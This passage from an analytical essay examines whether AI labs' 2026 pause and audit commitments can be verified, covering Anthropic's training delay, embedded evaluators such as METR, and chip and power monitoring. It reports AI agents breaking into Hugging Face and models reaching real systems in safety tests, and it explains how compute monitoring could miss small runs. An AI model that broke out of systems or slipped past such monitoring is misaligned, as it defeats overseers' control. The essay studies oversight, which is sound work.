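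The European Union made a larger concession. In July 2026 it postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). That gave companies about 16 more months in the first case and 12 in the second. A year earlier, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, had publicly asked for two years. Both delays were shorter than that, so the companies could be disappointed without discounting the concession.

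It is not known how the same executives rated the postponement once they had it. A survey before and after would have resembled the second Stanford study, in which students thought less of the university's plan once it was no longer hypothetical. Frontier developers gained less from the postponement than other companies because the EU's separate duties for general-purpose models had already begun to apply in August 2025.

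### Washington and Beijing

In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. Two months later Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the United Nations Security Council that the United States totally rejected attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. Kratsios was rejecting a kind of arrangement, and would presumably have rejected it whichever country proposed it, so his statement should not be counted as a discount on a Chinese offer.

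After Trump met President Xi Jinping in September 2026, the two governments nevertheless agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other and a regular dialogue. Washington called it a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Chinese statement the next day called it a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as the Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026) reported. The American name implies an agenda about the most powerful future systems, while the Chinese name leaves room for subjects such as access to technology.

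A hotline is an easy concession to accept because it requires neither side to stop anything, and governments need one more when they distrust each other, as Kennedy and Khrushchev found in 1963. Agreement on a hotline is therefore weak evidence of how either side would receive an offer to pause.

American commentators mostly assume that China would not reciprocate a pause. Olson reports an expectation that it would be unlikely to cooperate with any voluntary slowdown, and Sacks said of the proposed regulator that "China's gonna win if we do this". Beijing had made no offer for them to discount, so they were predicting its behaviour and using the prediction to argue against restraint by American companies. The Fudan summary suggests that at least some Chinese specialists understood that Anthropic's June proposal required both countries to stop, with checks. It does not show whether their government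 would agree.

Beijing has grounds for suspicion as well. Amodei wants to keep export controls, and Mowshowitz lists three bills he supports that are meant to restrain China, on chip security and related matters. Amodei also wrote that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first. A Chinese official who read both essays could believe everything Amodei wrote about safety and still conclude from his own statements that he wants China to stay behind. No official Chinese assessment of the essays is known.

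### Whether the companies had earned the discount

Some of the doubt comes from the companies' records. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the revised policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

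A broken or withdrawn promise should lower a rival's confidence, but how much depends on how often a sincere company would do the same. To illustrate with invented probabilities, suppose a rival is initially 50% confident that Anthropic is sincere. If it thinks a sincere developer would drop such a pledge under competitive pressure 30% of the time, and an insincere one 80% of the time, its confidence should fall to 27%. Anthropic then promised in September to admit embedded evaluators, and Amodei said in November that they had begun work. If a sincere company would keep that promise 90% of the time and an insincere one 40%, the rival's confidence should recover to 46%. A single broken or kept promise therefore does not settle whether a developer is sincere.

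The revised policy also helps a rival predict how long Anthropic's restraint would last. A company that pauses only while it is comfortably ahead can be expected to resume once others catch up. Rivals that want the November delay repeated therefore have a reason to respond with a delay of their own, because using the six weeks to close the gap would make Anthropic less likely to delay again.

In 2023, leading AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on subjects such as testing and security. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), outside researchers Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping these commitments. The average score was a little over 50%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. The average for protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, was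 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

A company may have scored low because it kept its commitments without saying so, which is plausible for security measures that are safer if kept secret. The scores therefore don't show how many commitments the companies broke. They suggest that outsiders who fully trusted the commitments had no good evidence for that trust. And because OpenAI scored so much higher than the average, a recipient who distrusts all AI companies equally is ignoring information.

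The commercial interests are also real. Sacks and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley have both argued that a slowdown brokered by the leading developers could freeze their lead in place, Olson reports. In the earlier example of a leader proposing a freeze, this objection was sound if the leader had stalled, but the evidence suggests that Anthropic has not. METR estimated in November that the company was improving its models' abilities at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report. A leader that is pulling away would give up some of its advantage to its followers in a slowdown. But competitors may have accelerated as much as Anthropic, and anyone who considers METR too close to the company will not be persuaded by its estimate.

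Critics have also pointed to Anthropic's share listing. Karpf said in September that Amodei was not worried enough to delay it. Anthropic went public on 19 November, raising $81 billion, and announced the training delay 11 days later. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Investors evidently did not treat the delay as a disaster, which weakens it as a costly signal, since an insincere company would also be willing to make an announcement that raised its share price. But the delay may not have caused the rise. Anthropic disclosed the same day that unreleased models had helped develop a new algorithm relevant to encryption, and that news may have pleased investors more than the delay worried them.

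Amodei's general reply is that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz, who follows the company closely and wants stricter measures than it does, finds the record mixed. On LessWrong, RogerDearnaley defended Anthropic's refusal to stop unilaterally. He argued that if Anthropic believes AI would go well about 80% of the time in its own hands and 60% in anyone else's, dropping out of the race would make the world less safe. The argument is valid, but any competitor with a similar opinion of itself could make it too.

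### Similar demands from people with less to gain

These reactions are a poor sample, because journalists quote the sharpest remarks and a competitor that privately thought the November delay reasonable had little reason to say so. Endorsements are also weak evidence, since they require almost nothing of the endorser. No one asked Vance or Zuckerberg to rate the same proposal attributed to someone else, so their reactions don't show how much the source mattered.

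Similar demands from other sources provide a rough substitute. In July 2026, 1,134 staff at OpenAI and other AI companies made an appeal that Constantin counts as a forerunner of OpenAI's November proposal. Employees often own shares in their companies, so they are not neutral either, but most would not run a regulator or decide when to release a model. Independent researchers have been calling for a slowdown since at least 2023. The administration accepted none of these appeals, which suggests that much of its resistance in September was to slowing down, whoever proposed it.

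Distrust extends beyond the companies. Olson writes that few people trust safety advocates from inside the industry, because many organisations in the field employ former OpenAI and Anthropic staff or accept free use of the companies' models. A sceptic who treats a researcher's warning and a chief executive's warning alike may be reasoning soundly from those ties, or may just dislike the message.

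Amodei has changed his mind since 2023, when outsiders proposed a pause and he thought it made little sense. He still holds that view of the 2023 proposal, explaining that the models of the time were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about the dangers, whereas people can learn a lot from current ones. The reason is respectable, but Anthropic was also behind OpenAI in 2023 and is ahead of it now, so a critic can explain both opinions by the company's position in the race. Karpf doubted that anyone could read the September essay neutrally. He wrote that readers who think of Amodei as the good man of AI will find responsible leadership in it, and those who think him a huckster will find more of the same.

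## What can be checked about an AI pause, audit or disclosure

Confirming that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 would require knowing when the company had planned to start and when it actually started. As Tech Trenches objects, outsiders can see neither date. An embedded evaluator could probably learn both, but competitors would still have doubts that no record inside Anthropic could settle. The table applies the four questions to the delay.

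| Question | What outsiders can see now | What an embedded evaluator could see | What no inspection would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was it done? | Amodei's essay and a passage in the share prospectus | Dated plans, chip reservations and computing logs | Plans that nobody wrote down |
| Did it cost anything? | Product releases and the share price | Whether chips, data and staff were ready in November | What the missing six weeks would have earned |
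| Whom does it favour? | Released models and published revenue | Anthropic's unreleased models | Rivals' unreleased models |
| Will it last? | Who controls the company, and its record | The standard that must be met before training starts | What executives will decide if a rival pulls ahead |

### When the training was due to start

The best public evidence is the prospectus that Anthropic filed on 26 October, five weeks before the essay. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, a Reuters report, confirms the passage and says the stated reason for the pause was to strengthen protection against theft of the model's weights. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause* (2026) gives the same account but relies on Reuters, so it is not independent confirmation.

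The legal risk of a false prospectus persuaded even the critic at Tech Trenches that something had been delayed. But that risk is lower for inventing a delay than for hiding one, because investors who sue over a prospectus can generally recover only the losses that a false statement caused, and an invented delay would have made Anthropic look slower than it was. Still, Anthropic had little to gain from inventing bad news for investors, and it disclosed the delay before Amodei used it to argue for a law. The filing is therefore good evidence that he did not invent the delay for his essay.

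The two accounts differ in some details. Reuters described the training as already paused in October, whereas Amodei described a run due to start in November. The reported passage mentions only theft, while Amodei also mentioned alignment. Most likely, Anthropic had decided by October to postpone the November run and told investors the reason that mattered most to them. But the filing could refer to an earlier pause. An evaluator who could read the planning documents would soon know which explanation is correct.

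METR has shown that an evaluator with inside access can date training runs. It reported on 5 November that Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models in July, August to September, and September to October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. An evaluator with similar access could look for the next run's planned start in budgets and messages written before the delay, then check the computing logs in January. Anthropic treats information about training as commercially sensitive, but it let METR publish those months, so it could presumably let an evaluator confirm a start date.

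The same dates also fit Archimedes's suspicion, raised on LessWrong, that the delay was a natural gap between training rounds. A company that had finished three models in about four months might have spent November refining the newest one anyway.

### What Anthropic gave up

To test that suspicion, an evaluator would have to find out whether Anthropic could have started the run in November. If the data were not ready, or another project still needed the chips, the company gave up less than six weeks. It would also help to know how late the company's earlier runs started. If they typically started a month later than planned, only about two weeks of this delay would be unusual.

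How Anthropic used the chips matters because it has to pay for them either way. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that the company owes around $450 billion under cloud computing agreements over the next seven to ten years, most of which it cannot cancel. Spread evenly, that is roughly $5 billion to $7 billion every six weeks. If a large share of those chips had stood idle, the delay would have been very expensive. If Anthropic used them to refine existing models or serve customers, it recovered much of their value. An auditor could tell from computing logs which of these happened, but not how much the next model would have earned or whether a competitor would otherwise have fallen further behind.

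Outsiders have only indirect evidence about the delay. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic kept releasing products, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. These releases are weak evidence, because a training run starting in November would not have produced a product for months. The rise in the share price on 30 November is also weak evidence, because the index company MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes at that day's close, which forced index funds to buy it.

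An evaluator could also check what Anthropic did during the delay. Mathur reports that the company set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and plans to move more research into similar environments. An evaluator with access could test those clusters and ask the reassigned engineers what they were working on. Better security would benefit everyone who fears a stolen model, even if Anthropic gave up nothing by delaying.

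### Advantage and duration

The rules for protecting secrets may make it even harder for an evaluator to judge whom a delay favours. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, another Reuters report, published by The Indian Express, says that developers and evaluators have discussed measures including a ban on working inside two laboratories at once. The ban would prevent an evaluator from carrying one company's methods to another, but also from comparing the companies' unreleased models. A government agency with staff in every laboratory could compare them if all the companies trusted it with their secrets.

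Public documents are more useful for judging whether the restraint will last. American officials believed in Gorbachev's troop cuts but feared that hardliners would remove him. Mowshowitz explains that Anthropic's founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, so competitors have less reason to fear that investors will remove Amodei for being cautious.

The founders can protect a delay from shareholders, but the filing also gives rivals reason to expect any delay to be short. Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that Anthropic's core business plan is to have its AI improve the next generation of AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so.

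In the passage StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei wrote that Anthropic would require a higher standard of alignment and security for its next models than it had at the time. If that standard consists of written tests, an evaluator could report in January whether the company had passed them before it began training. But the evaluator could report only that executives said they were satisfied if the standard depends on their judgment.

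### Monitoring chips, power and workloads

Rival states are unlikely to give each other's evaluators the access a colleague would have, so researchers have looked for ways to check AI agreements that require less access. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six largely independent approaches. One uses security features built into AI chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. Many of these technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested.

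Each kind of measurement can detect something different:

- **Chip counts** show how much computing a company could do. They do not show what it is doing.
- **Power readings** show how hard a data centre is working. A site that is drawing very little power is probably not training a large model, but a busy one may be training a model or serving customers.
- **Traffic between chips** helps to separate those uses, because thousands of chips that are training one model must constantly exchange their results.
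- **Repeated calculations** test whether a company has described a job truthfully. The company saves copies of the model during training, and an inspector reruns part of the work to see whether one copy leads to the next. This cannot reveal a job that the company never declared.

A pause in pretraining would be easier to check in these ways than a pause in all training. Much of the training after pretraining consists of having the model produce answers and scoring them, and to an outsider, producing those answers looks a lot like answering customers.

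Anthropic has prototyped a more specific check, which tests whether a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights. If a company promised to use only an approved model for some purpose, the check could confirm that a given answer came from that model. It would not detect another model running on machines outside the system.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* covers only work that uses thousands of advanced chips, so it leaves out small experiments. Suppose monitors flag any job that uses 10,000 chips for a week, or 70,000 chip-days. A team that tests a new training method on 500 chips for three days uses 1,500 chip-days, so it could run 46 such tests with less computing than one flagged job. A data centre busy with customers' requests would look much the same while the tests ran.

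Those tests could cancel out the pause. If one of them led to a method that halved the computing needed, a training run planned for 12 weeks would take six. The company could then start six weeks late and still finish on the original date, without breaking its promise. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges in its June policy framework that the computing needed to train dangerous models may fall and that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make sense.

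METR's findings suggest that an inspector who could only count chips and read power meters would have missed most of the acceleration METR found at Anthropic. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. They attributed about 80% of it to the use of AI in research, though they called that number very uncertain.

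Anthropic's 14-day wait before building on a new model is even harder to monitor because it exempts research on alignment and security, so compliance depends on the purpose of the work. A log could record which jobs used the new model, but someone would have to decide, for example, whether a tool for finding faults in training code served safety or capability. Tech Trenches notes that Amodei suggested an evaluator could judge such cases but did not say that anyone would check the 14 days or publish the log.

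### Employees who might speak up

Jacob Young, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, argued that someone would blow the whistle if Anthropic were using the delay as cover to race ahead. Whistleblowing is a form of verification, and its strength depends on how many people know the truth and how safe they feel. If 50 employees know the real schedule and each has an independent 2% chance of exposing a false one, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. If fear reduces each person's chance to 0.5%, the chance of any exposure falls to 22%. Colleagues influence each other, so their decisions would not be independent, but silence is still weaker evidence of an honest schedule when staff are afraid.

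In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report. OpenAI disputed this. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but Balesni said that his former colleagues had become afraid to speak. If so, the dismissals weakened employees' ability to act as a check on OpenAI's promises, whatever the reason for them.

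In September, more than 200 researchers signed a public letter setting out minimum conditions for evaluators, including protection from retaliation. METR later proposed that developers also allow private interviews with staff, who will say less in front of a manager.

### Disclosures that outsiders cannot reproduce

OpenAI's proposal to measure AI progress by perplexity shows that a precise number can be impossible to check. A lower perplexity means the model is less uncertain about the next piece of a text. If a model gives the correct pieces of a three-piece text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely pieces each time.

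To reproduce a company's perplexity figure, outsiders would need the same text and the probabilities the model gave it, which they can't get for an unreleased model. They would also need to know how the company divided the text into pieces. Suppose two models each give a whole passage a probability of 1 in 4,096. If one divides the passage into four pieces and the other into six, their perplexities are 8 and 4. The lower score looks much better, although both models predicted the passage equally well.

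If developers agreed on a capability limit, as OpenAI proposes, a company close to the limit would have a reason to test its model on text that the model predicts badly. An embedded evaluator could prevent this by running the test on text the company had never seen and dividing the score by the number of characters instead of tokens. The result would be about as trustworthy as the evaluator. It would still not show whether the model could use its skill at prediction for tasks such as breaking into a computer system.

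Even outside investigators may at first see only part of the record behind an incident report. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, investigated at OpenAI's offices. They had planned a two-day visit, but The Indian Express reports that the work took six days over three visits, and that they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. If they had relied on what they first received, their report would have been based on incomplete records, and its readers would not have known.

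OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report and suggested changes to its emphasis and tone, some of which the investigators made. The investigators stood by their findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions was missing. But they also said that their decisions about drafting and redaction were affected by a wish not to deter other developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. Investigators who depend on such invitations have a reason to soften their reports.

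Legal duties can make companies disclose more. Anthropic's prospectus described safety tests in which four models had reached real computer systems, in sessions of 10 to 34 hours, and NDTV reported that the company had not previously disclosed these failures. Anthropic had published an account of similar incidents in July, when no prospectus required it. But a legal duty to report covers only what the law defines. Anthropic's June framework defines critical safety incidents to include the theft or malicious alteration of a model's weights. A security flaw that the company repaired before anyone used it would presumably not qualify.

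### What evaluators may see and publish

Amodei modelled embedded evaluators on the banking supervisors who work inside the largest banks. In September he called these evaluators the key step in verifying any commitment to slow down, and said they should be able to examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished products. That month Anthropic named Faculty, a British AI company owned by Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, before settling what Faculty could see.

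In the negotiations that followed, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish as recently as 5 October, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. By 8 October, Anthropic appeared to have become more flexible. Anthropic said this account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

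On 15 October Anthropic announced the terms of access for METR, an outside evaluator. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or details of the models' architecture.

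Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. It can require METR to remove information in narrow categories defined in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what was removed. A rival can therefore learn that METR objects to a redaction.

METR was the only organisation with this level of access when Anthropic announced the scheme. Evaluators at the middle level receive less information but may also publish without approval. Those at the lowest level carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. They include SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit that was reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic was also in early talks with Hugging Face. A statement that "outside evaluators have reviewed our safety"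 could refer to very different arrangements, so a rival should ask how much access the evaluators had and whether they needed permission to publish.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that the work behind METR's well-known November report began well before the new embedded evaluator scheme and was separate from it, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that Anthropic's redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the acceleration would help others to go faster. An evaluator with no connection to METR could still read the unredacted report privately and say whether the evidence supported its conclusions.

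The size of the team is another limit. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory. He expected them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and to leave some things unreviewed. Six people could easily check something narrow, such as when one training run started, but they could not rule out that someone in a company of about 5,300 was using a new model for forbidden research.

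Karpf stressed that penalties back banking supervision, and those penalties also make secrecy matter less. American examiners generally keep their findings on individual banks confidential because the regulator can act on them. METR can publish its findings but has no power to make a company act on them, so it depends on readers to put pressure on the company. Redactions reduce that pressure, so they weaken METR more than secrecy weakens a bank regulator.

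A statutory audit could give an outsider powers of both kinds. Amodei's November proposal would let regulators block models, but a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress in October was much weaker, according to Tech Trenches. Under that bill, only the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The bill would also have overridden state rules on outside evaluation and incident reporting, though an Anthropic policy official said the company would revise that part. Because the company's proposals differed so much within six weeks, a recipient would need to read an audit law's text to know what it could detect.

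### Whether METR is independent

Industry sceptics say that METR is too close to Anthropic, and El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR* describes the ties. METR began as a team within the Alignment Research Center, under the former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano. Its founder and chief executive, Beth Barnes, previously worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, and its staff include former Anthropic employees. Some of its main funders have links to effective altruism, a movement long concerned about the dangers of AI. Sacks has publicly criticised METR's connections with people and investors close to Anthropic.

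METR says it accepts no money from the companies whose models it evaluates, or from their employees. It relies on donations, and said in August that it had raised $71 million in six months. But it accepts free access to models from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and could not do most of its work without that access.

This removes one pressure that corrupted the pollution audits in Gujarat, where plants paid their auditors, but leaves another because Anthropic still chooses its evaluators. In October the company listed four conditions for evaluators of frontier models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026): expertise, financial and operational independence, sufficient access, and freedom to publish. A developer could meet all four and still choose its own evaluator. Rumman Chowdhury, a former American science envoy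 for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know they give something up for privileged access, whether or not anyone says so. A public body that assigned evaluators from an approved list, as the Gujarat researchers assigned auditors, would reduce that pressure.

METR has criticised Anthropic in public. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on AI research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The reviewers thought a survey of how staff used the model provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and the way Anthropic had framed it. After the November report, METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote that, from her reading of the findings and of Anthropic's safety policy, the company seemed already to have crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration", as Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is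 Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

These examples are good evidence that METR will contradict Anthropic, but they do not fully answer Sacks's objection. A rival may worry more that METR and Anthropic share a view of what governments should do than that METR will flatter Anthropic. A finding that AI is accelerating its own development supports Amodei's case for a speed limit, and Tech Trenches, a critic of the company, calls it the strongest evidence for that case. Investors also learn from it that Anthropic is moving fast. The finding was awkward for a chief executive calling for a slowdown, but it was not clearly against the company's interests.

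A report that Anthropic had broken a promise to pause would be a better test, because it would damage both the company and its argument. If METR instead confirmed that Anthropic had kept the promise, the effect on a rival would depend heavily on how much the rival already trusted METR, as the calculation for a distrusted inspector shows.

### Matching a commitment and believing it

OpenAI matched Anthropic's pledge to admit evaluators, which shows that a checkable commitment can prompt a rival to make a matching one. In October, OpenAI said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and would announce details within weeks, so at that point it had matched what Anthropic promised more fully than it had matched what Anthropic did.

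OpenAI's pledge does not show that it had come to believe Anthropic. The pledge came within a day of the essay, a month before Anthropic announced what METR could see, so OpenAI cannot have been responding to an evaluator's findings. Competition for recruits could explain the pledge without any such belief. Amodei says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and those companies then become much more interested in the practice. A competitor could copy embedded evaluators to compete for recruits, even while thinking that Anthropic had adopted them only to attract staff.

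Political pressure could have the same effect. Independent evaluation was one of the four measures in the White House Accord, but the one-page text did not specify how to carry it out. The companies that signed could support it without trusting each other or accepting METR.

There is no known case of a rival or official trusting an AI developer's sincerity more because its commitment had become checkable. Such a case could easily have gone unnoticed, since the embedded evaluators had been working for less than two months when Anthropic announced its delay, and a competitor that changed its mind would have little reason to say so publicly.

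Access did change some people's views of how fast Anthropic was moving, which is a separate question from why it had offered to slow down. Mowshowitz writes that METR's own team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, and that its report led many readers to expect powerful AI sooner.
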